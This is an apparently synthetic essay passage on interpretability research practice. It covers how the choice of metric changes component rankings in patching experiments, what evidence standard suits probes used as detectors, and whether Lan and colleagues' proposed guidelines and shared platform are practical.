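They added that the choice of measure can change which components seem important in a patching experiment. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and its score is positive when it prefers the right one. Patching one component raises the score from −4 to −2 on one input, and patching another raises it from 0 to 1 on a second input. The first patch raises the score by twice as much, but it raises the probability of the right answer by only about 10 percentage points, from 2% to 12%, while the second raises it by 23, from 50% to 73%. A researcher could defend either ranking, so readers need to know which measure she used and whether the other would have changed her conclusion.

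The guideline for probing makes sense when a researcher claims that a network uses some information. If it were applied to every probe, detectors would be held to the wrong standard of evidence, because their performance on unfamiliar data matters more than causation. Lan and colleagues anticipated this kind of problem. They wanted guidelines to set minimal requirements and stay open to revision, and they warned against treating a completed checklist as proof of quality.

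Lan and colleagues' opening example could also support the existing system, since an ordinary research paper resolved the contradiction. A platform might have resolved it sooner, but it would need many researchers to contribute regularly, and Lan and colleagues accepted that it would be of little use without them. Researchers can get a publication from contributing to BlackboxNLP, but they would need another reason to spend time on unpublished checks for the platform.
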